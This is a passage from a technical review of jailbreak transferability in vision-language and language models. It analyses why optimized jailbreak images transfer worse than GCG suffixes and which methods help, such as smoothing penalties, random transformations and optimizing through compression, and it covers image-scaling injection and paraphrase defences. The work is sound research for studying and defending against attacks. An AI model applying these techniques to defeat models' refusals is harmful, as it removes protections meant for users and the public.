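| With the shortcut | 12.9 | 25.6 | 34.7 | 71.3 | 46.8 | 25.6 |
| With the real tokenizer | 0.0 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 47.5 | 7.8 | 0.0 |

Images made at temperatures 2 and 4 kept almost all of their success with the real tokenizer. Those made at 8 and 10 lost most or all of it, probably because they depended on blends that the real model never receives. Images made at temperature 1 also failed, even though the shortcut blended tokens least there, so blending can't explain every loss. A continuous search can overfit the approximation it runs on and fail even on the model it was meant for. Such overfitting can't fully explain why images fail on other models, because those made at temperature 6 kept two-thirds of their success with the real tokenizer and still didn't transfer. They were made with a continuous search, so the experiment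 doesn't show how well an image would transfer if the search had swapped one image token at a time, as GCG does with text.

Coarse images would allow a cleaner test of whether the number of free values affects transfer. A picture made of 14 flat colored squares has 42 adjustable numbers and about $10^{101}$ possible versions, roughly as many as there are 20-token suffixes. Researchers could optimize such pictures on a fixed set of surrogate VLMs, repeat the search with hundreds and thousands of squares, and compare transfer among images that work equally well on the surrogates. If transfer got worse as the number of squares increased, this would indicate that the number of free values matters. The 14-square pictures might fail to jailbreak even the surrogates, which would mean an image jailbreak needs finer detail than 14 squares can provide.

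Researchers could test the effect of continuity by searching the same coarse pictures once by following the gradient in small steps and once by swapping colors from a fixed palette. They could test the effect of the number of surrogates by optimizing the full image on eight ordinary VLMs, then 16, then 32.

The closest existing work is UltraBreak, the universal image from Cui and colleagues, which used a single surrogate. Their search applies random transformations to the image, so that a pattern has to survive them to be useful. It also penalizes total variation, the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels. In its usual form, for an image *x* with pixels in row *i* and column *j*, this is

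$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{i,j}\big(|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}|+|x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|\big).$$

Smooth images have lower total variation than noisy ones. Cui and colleagues found that these restrictions made the loss harder to minimize, so they also loosened the objective, as Yang and colleagues did for text. They rewarded replies close in meaning to the intended answer instead of rewarding only its exact tokens.

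Attack success fell by more than half on three open VLMs when the pixels were less restricted, including on one VLM from a different family than the surrogate. This is the strongest evidence that the usual image search overfits, because restricting the search improved transfer without adding surrogates. Rando and colleagues had suggested this kind of fix for Chameleon.

It doesn't show that the number of free values is the cause, though. Every pixel in UltraBreak remains adjustable, and the penalty only discourages some patterns more than others. Since the surviving patterns resemble letters, the restrictions may have worked by steering the search toward something models already share. Zou and colleagues noticed a similar tendency in text, though they call the observation anecdotal. Suffixes made on several requests and models more often contained recognizable phrases, some of which roughly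 described the reply the search was trying to produce.

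## Does each model receive images through an interface of its own?

Two VLMs can take the same image file, but each language backbone receives only the vectors that its own encoder and projector make from it. Gupta and colleagues, who showed that text suffixes transfer between VLMs where images had not, think this is why the images failed. They see text as data that all models share, and an image as more like a disturbance of the language model's internal vectors. They compare this disturbance to a brain implant.

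Gupta and colleagues therefore sort attacks by where they act. Data-space attacks change the input that models share, such as the words of a prompt, while representation-space attacks change a model's internal vectors. They hold that data-space attacks can transfer, but that representation-space attacks can't unless the two models' internal vectors happen to align. They count an image jailbreak as a representation-space attack even though the attacker only changes pixels.

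A better search should find images that transfer if overfitting is the only obstacle, but it may still fail if the difficulty comes from the interface through which the target model receives images.

### Two models that differ only on the inside

The argument starts from a very simple model. It turns an input *x* into a list of *H* internal numbers, φ(*x*), and computes one output by weighting them:

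$$f(x)=w\cdot\varphi(x).$$

The output might stand for how strongly the model leans towards complying. Now build a twin that holds the same information in different coordinates. Take any invertible matrix *Q*, and give the twin the internal vector $\varphi'(x)=Q^{-1}\varphi(x)$ and the weights $w'=Q^{\top}w$. The two changes cancel:

$$f'(x)=w'\cdot\varphi'(x)=w^{\top}Q\,Q^{-1}\varphi(x)=w\cdot\varphi(x)=f(x).$$

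The twin models give the same output for any input, so a data-space attack, which changes only the input, transfers perfectly between them.

Suppose the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the internal numbers. The original's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$, while the twin's changes by

$$w'\cdot\delta=(Q^{\top}w)\cdot\delta=w\cdot(Q\delta).$$

For example, suppose the original model has two internal numbers and uses only the first. Its twin stores the same numbers in the opposite order, so it uses only the second. Adding 1 to the first number raises the original's output by 1 but doesn't change the twin's.

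How much of the attack survives depends on *Q*. Gupta and colleagues work this out for a random rotation, with reflections allowed. If δ has a fixed length, the attacker does best by pointing it along *w*. The fraction of the effect that carries over to the twin is then

$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}=\cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between *w* and its rotated copy. The copy points in a random direction, and in a space with many dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. *R* is zero on average and has a variance of 1/*H*. It is negative half the time, which means that the attack pushes the twin slightly the wrong way. Its average size and the chance that it reaches some level *t* are

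$$\mathbb{E}|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}},\qquad \Pr(|R|\ge t)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(H-1)\,t^{2}}{2}\right).$$

Open models with seven or eight billion parameters often have 4,096 internal dimensions. The table shows the formulas' results for that width and two others.

| Dimensions *H* | Average size of the transferred fraction | Upper limit on the chance of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.5% | 12 in a thousand |
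| 4,096 | 1.2% | 2.6 in a billion |
| 16,384 | 0.6% | 5 in $10^{36}$ |

The average size of the harm falls as $1/\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the number of dimensions, so a model needs four times as many dimensions to halve it. Gupta and colleagues write that the size of the harm falls exponentially with $H$, but this is true only of the chance of a large transfer.

The fixed length of δ also matters. In this linear model, an attacker could offset a drop to 1.2% by making δ about eighty times longer, which would then push the twin in the right direction about half the time. Real language models rescale their internal vectors before each layer processes them, so lengthening δ would probably help much less.

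### Attacks on inner layers and soft prompts

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on image classifiers. They trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The networks differed only in their random starting point, and each classified about 95% of pictures correctly. The researchers then looked for a single pattern that would make a network assign 20 pictures from one category to a different, chosen category. They added the pattern either to the pixels or to the internal vectors at one of four layers, and optimized it on one, three, five or seven networks.

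Pixel patterns worked about as well on the other networks as on the surrogates, or slightly less well. Inner-layer patterns also broke their surrogates but did much less to other networks. Some layer 1 patterns partly transferred, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much at that depth. Allowing stronger patterns improved success only on the surrogates, and using more surrogates didn't seem to help.

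But the pixel attack may have had an unfair advantage. The limits on the pattern ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest limit is a quarter of the full range and about four times what M-Attack allows. A pattern that strong could add features of the chosen category over the picture, which any competent classifier would detect.

In the equivalent test for language models, Gupta and colleagues used AdvBench requests to optimize a soft prompt of 80 vectors on one model, then placed it in front of another model's word vectors. This requires vectors with the same number of dimensions in both models, so they sorted eight models into three groups, with 2,048, 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions. Each group mixed families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The researchers optimized five soft prompts separately on each model, and these mostly failed to make the other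 models in the group more harmful.

The searches were unstable, producing a strong soft prompt in one run and a weak one in the next. Gupta and colleagues accept that this limits their conclusions about language models. A soft prompt that barely works on its own model provides little evidence about transfer, but the soft prompts that did work on their own models also failed on others.

More importantly, they didn't run GCG on the same eight models. For the text side of the comparison, they cite the 2023 suffix experiment and describe its result as a gain of about 24% in their own rating of harmful and helpful replies, a rating the 2023 paper didn't use. The soft prompt and suffix results therefore come from different target models and different judges, and some of these eight models might have resisted suffixes too.

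### When soft prompts do transfer

Gupta and colleagues next looked for models similar enough for soft prompts to transfer. They further trained a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each of three datasets for up to 800 steps, saving a copy every 200 steps, which gave 13 versions including the original. Soft prompts transferred consistently among them, and many worked as well on the target as on the surrogate. The searches were just as erratic as before, so instability can't be the main reason soft prompts failed to transfer between independent models.

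To measure how similar two models are internally, the researchers gave both the same 100 texts and recorded the vectors at a given layer. Call them $a_i$ in one model and $b_i$ in the other. The average cosine compares them text by text:

$$\mathrm{AvgCosine}=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\frac{a_i\cdot b_i}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_i\rVert}.$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the models' patterns of similarity. Let *K* be the table of all products $a_i\cdot a_j$, which records how alike any two texts are inside the first model, and let *L* be the same table for the second. Then

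$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{Tr}(LL)}}.$$

Rotating one model's representations can change the average cosine between the two models, but it doesn't change CKA. Suppose one model represents two texts as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other rotates both vectors by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Each text's vectors in the two models are perpendicular, so the average cosine is 0. But the rotation leaves the dot products within each model unchanged, so *K* equals *L* and CKA is 1. The cosine can therefore detect the one difference that blocks transfer in the twin model, but CKA can't.

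| Models compared | Average cosine | CKA | Soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one Llama model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | Transfer consistently |
| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 | Mostly fail |

Some independent models are thus almost perpendicular by cosine but almost identical by CKA, as they would be if one model's vectors were a rotated copy of the other's. That fits the theory well, though the highest CKA values may be inflated because the formula as written omits the "centered" step, which subtracts the average vector first. Without it, the large common component that internal vectors usually share can make any two texts look alike in both models.

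The 13 versions also share nearly all of their weights and presumably respond to most inputs in similar ways, so the experiment can't show that aligned coordinates in particular made the soft prompts transfer. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues called geometric alignment one sufficient condition and left room for others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the revised abstract for an ICLR 2026 workshop, calls it "the deciding mechanism", a much stronger claim that the evidence from these 13 versions doesn't support.

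### Before and after the projector

Gupta and colleagues compared VLMs' vectors for 100 CIFAR-10 pictures after the encoder, after the projector, and in the last layer of the language model. After the projector, no two VLMs had similar vectors, but by the last layer, VLMs with the same backbone represented the pictures almost identically. Each VLM's backbone had evidently learned to process the output of its own projector.

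The researchers then optimized a picture's projected vectors directly, using only the language model. The altered vectors also jailbroke other VLMs. From this they conclude that the projector is what stops ordinary image jailbreaks from transferring.

The attacks that the paper's abstract calls image jailbreaks are soft prompts that start out as an image but contain no pixels. The experiment skips the encoders and projectors of both the surrogate and the target, and feeds the same vectors directly into their language models. There may be no image that would produce these vectors, and nobody could send them to a closed chatbot.

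Soft prompts had failed to transfer between independent language models, so success here makes sense only if the targets had closely related backbones. Many Prismatic VLMs are built on the same chat model. If the targets were among these, the experiment largely repeats the Llama result. It still helps locate the problem, because images optimized at the pixel level had failed to transfer even between VLMs with a common backbone. If vectors do transfer between such models, the problem arises somewhere between the pixels and the backbone.

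The few partial successes that Schaeffer and colleagues found also support the interface explanation, because they disappeared when the projector effectively started joint training from different values. Nobody seems to have measured the cosine similarity after the projector for those near-identical models. If it fell along with the success rate, the case for the interface explanation would be much stronger.

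### Pixels are shared input too

An image file is shared input just as a sentence is. When the twin argument is applied to pixels, it actually predicts that image jailbreaks will transfer. Write a VLM as *g*(*P*(*x*)), where *P* is the encoder and projector together and *g* is the backbone. Give a second VLM the rotated interface $P'(x)=Q^{-1}P(x)$ and a backbone that has learned to undo the rotation, $g'(z)=g(Qz)$. For any change δ to the pixels,

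$$g'(P'(x+\delta))=g(Q\,Q^{-1}P(x+\delta))=g(P(x+\delta)).$$

With a random rotation, the projected vectors of these two models would be almost perpendicular, yet every image jailbreak would transfer perfectly. A low cosine after the projector therefore can't explain the failure by itself. The same objection applies to the argument in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* that a change to the pixels can't transfer because it produces perpendicular vectors in different models.

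Some suffixes transfer between independent language models even though one model's internal vectors are nearly perpendicular to another's. But a shared input does not guarantee transfer, even for text. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* covers 33 jailbreaks on 20 open models and reports more transfer between models that represent harmless prompts in similar ways. Transfer also increased when the researchers trained models on harmless material to make them more similar. So even for attacks in data space, transfer depends partly on how the models process the data.

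Classifiers also have private inner layers, yet pixel attacks transfer from one classifier to another. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far an input has to move before a classifier changes its answer, and found that the boundaries of different classifiers lie close together in any direction. They also found that adversarial changes fill a space of about 25 dimensions around an input, and that larger spaces are more likely to overlap between models. They explain transfer by how models respond to inputs, without reference to the models' internal coordinates. They also constructed cases in which transfer fails, so models can't be assumed to respond similarly.

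An attack can target a model's inner layers and still transfer, as long as it works by changing pixels. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* reports that attacks that alter a picture to change the activations in a classifier's intermediate layers often transfer better than any others. The literature calls these "feature space attacks", a name that is easy to confuse with the representation-space attacks of Gupta and colleagues. A feature-space attack changes pixels, and each target model then computes its own internal vectors from them. M-Attack works this way.

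So the theory must also assume that VLMs respond differently to unusual pixels. This is plausible because training teaches a projector and a backbone to work together on ordinary pictures, and two VLMs can respond alike to all of those but differently to patterns that neither saw in training. In their discussion, Gupta and colleagues similarly suggest that vision components pick up brittle features specific to each model, while language models process text more robustly and uniformly.

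With this premise added, the interface theory is no longer really an alternative to overfitting, because an image that exploits a quirk of one encoder and projector has overfitted to them. The theory adds the claim that the quirks are in the encoder and projector, and the experiment with projected vectors gives that claim some support. The cosines between ordinary pictures support it much less, because they compare coordinates rather than the responses to strange images that the premise is about.

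### Images that get through anyway

Gupta and colleagues list three ways in which earlier images that did transfer differed from the images of Schaeffer and colleagues. Some had meaningful content, as in FigStep. Some drew out generally toxic text without making the model follow harmful instructions. Others aimed at one particular output, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work for any request. Gupta and colleagues don't claim to know which difference matters, but they suggest that a universal jailbreak is the most demanding goal, and that the resulting images may be especially brittle and so "more representation-space like".

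Universality probably isn't the explanation, because the single-request images of Rando and colleagues transferred no better. The reply also weakens the theory. All of these images enter through the same encoder and projector. If some count as data-space attacks and others as representation-space attacks, the label no longer depends on where the attack enters, and researchers might apply it only after seeing whether the image transferred.

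In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence against a strictly private interface. They studied Gemma 3 4B, an open adapter VLM from Google. For a word such as "Jupiter", they recorded the model's internal vector at a chosen layer and subtracted the average over 100 other words. They then optimized the pixels of a grey image until the model's vectors for the image at that layer pointed in the same direction, and asked GPT-5 what the image showed.

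The target of the search was therefore a direction in one model's internal representations, which the image could reach only through that model's own interface. GPT-5 still recognized many of the resulting images. When given the category as a hint, it named about half of the animals and activities and 70% of the seasons in images made at the first layer. Guessing would score 25% on the seasons, since there are only four. Without hints, GPT-5 reliably recognized only the animals.

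Wybitul and colleagues built each image from layers at many resolutions, from 8 × 8 to 448 × 448 pixels, and added random shifts and noise during the search. They say that an unconstrained search over individual pixels tends to find patterns that exploit quirks of one model and transfer poorly. Transfer therefore depends on the search method as well as the interface. But these images show things like animals, and none had to overcome a refusal, so the study doesn't show that a jailbreak could transfer in the same way.

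It also seems to conflict with the low cosines after the projector. If images of a dog point towards the backbone's own vector for "dog" from the first layer on, two VLMs with the same backbone should place dog pictures in similar positions. Perhaps only a small part of an image vector carries the concept, and the rest varies freely between models. Wybitul and colleagues subtracted the common component and gave more weight to the relevant patches, but the average cosine is calculated without either step.

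UltraBreak is a closer test because it is an actual jailbreak, and it transferred to several open VLMs with their own projectors. Cui and colleagues blame the failure of earlier attacks on the usual loss, which they say has many sharp minima that fit only the surrogate. A smoother loss and restricted pixels improved transfer without any change to the targets, so separate projectors can't block transfer entirely. The interface may still matter, though, because transfer was far from complete on most targets.

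### Are real models rotated copies of each other?

Gupta and colleagues concede that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation. Later work suggests that the difference is closer to a rotation than one might expect, but that the rotation is far from random.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed, for each of several thousand words, the internal direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They then took pairs of language models from different families, fitted one rotation between them on 6,000 words, and used it to carry over the directions for 300 other words. Adding a carried-over direction to the target model also shifted the probabilities of about 2,500 other words. These shifts had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.78 with those produced by the target's own direction. The best linear map, which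 may also stretch and skew, reached 0.78 to 0.85. A rotation fitted on mismatched words did not reproduce the pattern.

Murphy and Brostow also explain why they consider rotations. A language model rescales each internal vector to a standard length before passing it to a layer, and a change of coordinates is compatible with this step only if it is a rotation, possibly combined with a uniform change of scale. This supports the choice of *Q* in the twin model, but it doesn't explain why two independently trained models should differ by anything close to a rotation. They offer only a conjecture about that. The question of whether models converge on common representations is more directly relevant to suffixes.

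The same method worked on a VLM's image vectors. Murphy and Brostow took the directions for "dog" and "elephant" from Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, and rotated the difference between them into the coordinates of Qwen3-VL-2B. They added the result to the vectors that leave the vision encoder, just before the component that passes them to the language model. The VLM then reported an elephant when shown a photograph of a dog. Over 24 pairs of objects and four source models, the swap worked 87% of the time, versus 99% with the VLM's own directions. When they applied the change to only half of the picture, the VLM usually reported the new object only in that half.

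Other attempts to move internal directions between models have had more mixed results, and they also needed a fitted map. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used one to steer Llama 3 8B with directions from the 1B and 3B models, and the effect was usually similar to that of the 8B model's own directions. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a transferred direction that changes the language of the answer worked well for some languages and badly for others, and directions for following format instructions did worse. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that a map is needed because the internal states of two models have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions.

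These results support the narrower claim of Gupta and colleagues, that raw internal vectors don't carry over between models, but they also show that one model's vectors can often be translated into another's. This makes little practical difference when the target is closed, because fitting the map requires access to both models' internals. Without that access, an attacker can't predict the map, even if it is a simple rotation. The directions in these studies mostly concern words, objects and languages, so it is unclear how well a direction that switches off refusals would work after translation into a VLM's image vectors.

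A picture of an elephant doesn't have to be mapped from one VLM's coordinates to another's, because each VLM's encoder and projector convert it into that VLM's own coordinates. They learned to do this from ordinary pictures, and nothing in their training ensures that a pattern that makes one backbone comply will have the same effect on another.

### Models with a shared vocabulary for images

Gupta and colleagues tested only adapter VLMs. If both sizes of the early-fusion model Chameleon use the same image tokenizer, they receive an image as the same sequence of codes, much as they receive text. Under the theory, images should then count as data and have a fair chance of transferring. Rando and colleagues' images didn't transfer from the smaller Chameleon to the larger, but the larger one also resisted nearly all of the suffixes.

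Gupta and colleagues reply that the two Chameleon models probably represent images differently. That may be true, but independent language models also represent text in different coordinates, and suffixes still transfer between some of them. The reply works only if the models also respond differently to unusual images, which is the same extra assumption that the argument about adapter VLMs needs.

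Chameleon provides one test in which only the interface changes. Rando and colleagues trained one version of the tokenizer shortcut on ordinary pictures so that its vectors would point in the same direction as those of the real tokens. Jailbreak images made with this shortcut still stopped working entirely once the real tokenizer replaced it. So a jailbreak can depend entirely on the path from pixels to vectors.

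This is good evidence that the interface matters, and it counts against the idea that geometric alignment on ordinary pictures is enough for transfer. It isn't conclusive for adapter VLMs, because the real tokenizer also rounds each vector to one of a fixed set of codes, which a projector doesn't do, and rounding alone could destroy a fine pattern.

Researchers could avoid this problem in adapter VLMs by freezing one encoder and one backbone, then training several projectors between them on the same data from different random starts. Because the backbone is frozen, it can't learn to undo a rotation, and every projector has to map ordinary images to inputs the backbone can already use. If an image optimized through one projector failed through the others, the projectors would have to differ in how they treat unusual pixels. If it worked through all of them, the projector could hardly be the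 main obstacle to transfer, and researchers would have to look instead at the encoder or at how training changes the backbone.

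## How much do resizing and other preprocessing matter?

Chatbot software usually changes an uploaded image before the vision encoder receives it. The software may compress, shrink or crop the image, or add a border, and these steps can change the exact pixel values that an optimized pattern depends on. If the surrogate and the target prepare images differently, a jailbreak could be damaged before it reaches the target's encoder. That would explain poor transfer more simply than overfitting or separate interfaces, and attackers could get around it more easily.

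### From upload to encoder

Many apps first recompress a picture, usually as JPEG. JPEG divides the picture into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds off the strength of each pattern. It rounds the fine patterns most, because people hardly notice when they are missing.

The software then resizes the picture by interpolation, calculating each new pixel from nearby old ones. To get the right shape, it may crop the edges or pad them with a blank border. Some systems cut a large picture into tiles and encode each tile separately. The last step is normalization, which subtracts a fixed average from each color value and divides the result by a fixed spread. Padding, tiling and normalization lose no information, but padding and tiling can change where a pattern falls on the encoder's grid of patches.

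The providers publish some of their preprocessing rules. By default, OpenAI keeps the original size of images sent to GPT-6 Astra unless a side is longer than 65,535 pixels. On the "high" setting, the image has to fit into 2,500 patches of 32 × 32 pixels. For the older GPT-4o, OpenAI fits the image into a 2,048-pixel square, shrinks its shorter side to 768 pixels and covers the result with 512-pixel tiles.

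Anthropic's *Vision* guide lists limits on an image's longer side (1,568 or 2,576 pixels, depending on the model) and on its number of 28 × 28 patches. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the service then pads the right and bottom edges until both sides are multiples of 28. Google's *Media resolution* page gives a default budget of 1,120 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and 4, but no pixel sizes.

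The table applies the OpenAI and Anthropic rules to two square images.

| Model | 512 × 512 image | 2,048 × 2,048 image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Unchanged | 768 × 768 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | Unchanged | 1,600 × 1,600 |
| Claude, standard resolution | Padded to 532 × 532 | 1,092 × 1,092 |
| Claude, high resolution | Padded to 532 × 532 | 1,932 × 1,932 |

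The jailbreak images of Schaeffer and colleagues were 512 × 512 pixels, so none of these rules would shrink them. Both companies also accept PNG files, which avoid JPEG's compression losses. The open model LLaVA-1.5 does shrink images of that size, to 336 × 336.

The published rules are incomplete. Anthropic mentions a format conversion without describing it, and neither company explains what happens to the pixels inside the model. But attackers can work out some of the missing details. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits used test pictures to identify how several commercial systems shrink images, then made images whose hidden instructions appeared only after shrinking.

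### Why coarse patterns survive

The simplest way to halve an image is to replace each block of 2 × 2 pixels with its average. Suppose an attacker has added a fine checkerboard to the picture, raising every other pixel by 8 and lowering the rest by 8. Each block then contains two raised and two lowered pixels, and the changes cancel. In a patch where the attacker has raised every pixel by 8, the change survives in full:

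$$\frac{8-8-8+8}{4}=0,\qquad \frac{8+8+8+8}{4}=8.$$

Random noise falls between these cases. If each pixel independently goes up or down by 8, the block averages typically differ from the original by about 4, so half the strength remains.

A checkerboard with squares of 2 × 2 pixels survives completely if its squares line up with the blocks. Shifting it sideways by one pixel erases it, because every block then covers half of a raised square and half of a lowered one. With squares of 16 × 16 pixels, the same shift affects only the edges of the squares.

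The result also depends on the interpolation method. If the software keeps the top left pixel of each block and discards the other three, the fine checkerboard turns into a uniform change of +8 or −8.

None of this has to hinder the search on the surrogate. If the search includes the averaging step, with $y=(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)/4$ as the new pixel, the gradient is the same for all four old pixels:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}=\frac{1}{4}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y}.$$

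The search therefore changes the values of the four averaged pixels together, rather than creating a checkerboard pattern that the averaging would erase. This fits the finished image to the surrogate's resizing, so the attack can weaken when the target shrinks the image by a different factor or compresses it.

### How much compression and resizing weaken an attack

*Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) measured how JPEG compression affects two types of image jailbreak. The older type makes a model continue text that is already toxic, while the paper's own type makes it respond to harmless text with toxic words. Both could change each pixel value by up to 32 on a 0–255 scale. The table shows the percentage of replies that the classifier Llama Guard 3 marked as unsafe. JPEG quality settings of 95 and 90 out of 100 are both light compression.

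| Model and requests | Image type | Ordinary picture | Jailbreak, no JPEG | Quality 95 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, AdvBench | Older | 16.9 | 25.5 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, HarmBench | New | 39.2 | 75.5 | 52.0 | 49.5 |
| InstructBLIP, AdvBench | Older | 62.1 | 77.9 | 75.3 | 60.8 |
| InstructBLIP, AdvBench | New | 62.1 | 83.6 | 82.9 | 65.6 |
| InstructBLIP, HarmBench | Older | 56.3 | 73.7 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
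| InstructBLIP, HarmBench | New | 56.3 | 84.8 | 81.5 | 71.2 |

The paper concludes that compression neutralizes the older images while the new ones remain robust, but this contrast is less clear after subtracting the rate for an ordinary picture. On LLaVA-1.5, the new image added 36 points without compression but only 10 at quality 90. On InstructBLIP with AdvBench, its effect fell from about 21 points to less than 4. With HarmBench requests, the older image kept a slightly larger share of its effect than the new one. Compression at quality 90 removed more than 70% of the effect in four of the six rows and 40 to 50% in the other two.

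Other kinds of processing weaken the attacks by different amounts. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) tested jailbreak images on Qwen-VL, where the best attack succeeded 92% of the time on unaltered images. JPEG compression and blur reduced success to a low level, resizing and cropping reduced it noticeably, and mild random noise and small color shifts left it fairly high. This fits the averaging example, since blur averages neighboring pixels and can erase the attacker's pattern, while mild noise leaves it in place.

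Preprocessing can also weaken image attacks other than jailbreaks. *MissClick* (2026) attacked two VLMs that are given a screenshot and return the point to click. Attacks meant to cause any wrong click succeeded 75% and 73% of the time, but after blur or JPEG at quality 75 the rates fell below 21% and 17%. The success rate of attacks meant to cause a click on a chosen point fell below 5%. Using blur or JPEG as a defense would also affect ordinary use, because both made the models less accurate on clean screenshots.

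However, some adversarial images survive heavy compression. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) attacked two models that control robots from camera images, using a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to alter the images without strictly limiting the change to each pixel. At JPEG quality 10, which visibly degrades a picture, the attack still made the models fail 90% and 100% of the time, compared with 23% and 14% on clean images. Image generators tend to produce larger, smoother changes than a search over single pixels, which may explain why this attack survived compression. But making a robot fail is also easier than getting a model to comply with a harmful request.

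Attackers can prepare for preprocessing by including it in the search. The usual method, expectation over transformation, minimizes the average loss over random alterations *T* of the image *a*:

$$\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\mathcal{L}(T(a))\big].$$

In practice, the program applies a few randomly chosen alterations at each step.

The reported benefit of this method for content-altering images is small. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) added it to several attacks and tested the images on four models after JPEG compression. FOA-Attack's average success rate rose from 40% to 46%, while M-Attack's stayed at 38%. The paper nevertheless calls the improvement substantial for all the attacks. M-Attack's search already crops and resizes the image at random, which may be why adding the method didn't help it.

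*MissClick* cautions that its figures don't establish robustness against an attacker who optimizes through the compression. The JPEG results for jailbreaks have the same limitation, since they show how fragile the images are when nobody has tried to make them withstand compression.

### Failures that preprocessing can't explain

Preprocessing could in principle explain why image jailbreaks don't transfer, because light compression can remove most of their effect. But they also fail to transfer between open VLMs whose preprocessing must have been nearly the same.

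Schaeffer and colleagues describe their image size, starting images and optimizer, but not how each model's software resized or normalized the images. They computed gradients back to the input image, so the optimization presumably included these steps. Their images failed even on VLMs with the same encoder as the surrogate. VLMs that share an encoder normally use the same input size and normalization, although one might crop an image that another pads.

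Their experiments with near-identical models largely remove this doubt. The image jailbreak became less effective as a model trained for longer on the same data. Another epoch of training doesn't change how the model's software resizes a picture, so something inside the model must have changed.

The random transformations in UltraBreak's search discourage patterns that exploit a quirk of one encoder, so they should help images transfer even between models with identical preprocessing. They therefore don't show that preprocessing kept earlier images from transferring.

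Preprocessing may contribute more to poor transfer on closed models. It doesn't erase every optimized pattern there, since small pixel changes that alter what a model perceives in an image still work after preprocessing. But jailbreaks may be weakened more if they depend on finer detail than these changes, which imitate the features of a photograph.

Researchers could check this by resizing and compressing a jailbreak image the way a closed service does, then testing it on the surrogate. If the image no longer worked, preprocessing would be enough to explain its failure on the closed model. If it still worked, they would have to look for the cause in the target model or in a filter around it.

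### What rewriting does to a suffix

A text suffix normally reaches the target with every character intact. The target's tokenizer may split it into different tokens, and the chat software may place it among instructions that weren't there during the search, but no routine step degrades text the way resizing blurs an image. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested how well suffixes work when the prompt is altered before it reaches the model. They used GCG to optimize 20-token suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B together.

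In one test, ChatGPT paraphrased the whole prompt, including the suffix. It usually restated the request and dropped the meaningless string. On Vicuna, the success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for plain requests with no suffix. On Guanaco, it fell from 96% to 33%, compared with 31% for plain requests. A third model, Alpaca-7B, complied with 95% of plain requests, so a suffix could add almost nothing.

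In another test, they kept the characters but changed the tokens. These models' tokenizers build tokens by repeatedly merging shorter fragments, and the researchers skipped a random 40% of the merges. A word such as "studying" might then reach the model as "study" and "ing" instead of a single token. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Plain request, normal tokens | With suffix, normal tokens | Plain request, broken tokens | With suffix, broken tokens |
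|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 6 | 79 | 11 | 52 |
| Guanaco-7B | 31 | 95 | 33 | 52 |
| Falcon-7B | 78 | 70 | 73 | 78 |

New token boundaries weakened the suffixes considerably but did not disable them. The suffixes' effect fell from 73 points to 41 on Vicuna and from 64 to 19 on Guanaco. Falcon's row is uninformative because the model complied with most plain requests.

The search had used both models, so this isn't a test of transfer, but it does suggest how a suffix can still work on a model with a different tokenizer. A real tokenizer may also do less damage than random cuts, because it keeps common words and fragments whole.

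Suffixes are thus about as fragile as images when software rewrites them, but services have less reason to rewrite text. Large images take more computing power to process, so providers shrink them, usually with little harm to ordinary use. When Jain and colleagues paraphrased every prompt, the models they tested did about 10 to 15% worse on a standard benchmark. Paraphrasing also isn't a complete defense. With full access to Llama 2 as the paraphraser, the researchers found a prompt that made it return a 10-token adversarial string unchanged. They expected this to be much harder for an attacker who didn't know the paraphraser.

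## What do language models share that lets a suffix carry over?

A suffix usually reaches the target model unchanged, but it works only if the target also responds to it much as the surrogate did. Two language models might respond alike because they use the same tokens, were trained on similar text or represent information in similar ways, or because one was trained on the other's answers. Models from the same family often meet all of these conditions, so the most useful evidence comes from models that meet only some of them.

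### The same text in different tokens

When GCG searches for a suffix using several surrogate models, they need a shared vocabulary because GCG adds up their gradients, which have one entry for every token in the vocabulary. If one model has 32,000 tokens and another has 160,000, their gradients have different lengths, and entry 500 may refer to unrelated fragments of text, so the sum is meaningless. Zou and colleagues note that adding gradients works without trouble when the models use the same tokenizer, as the different sizes of Vicuna do.

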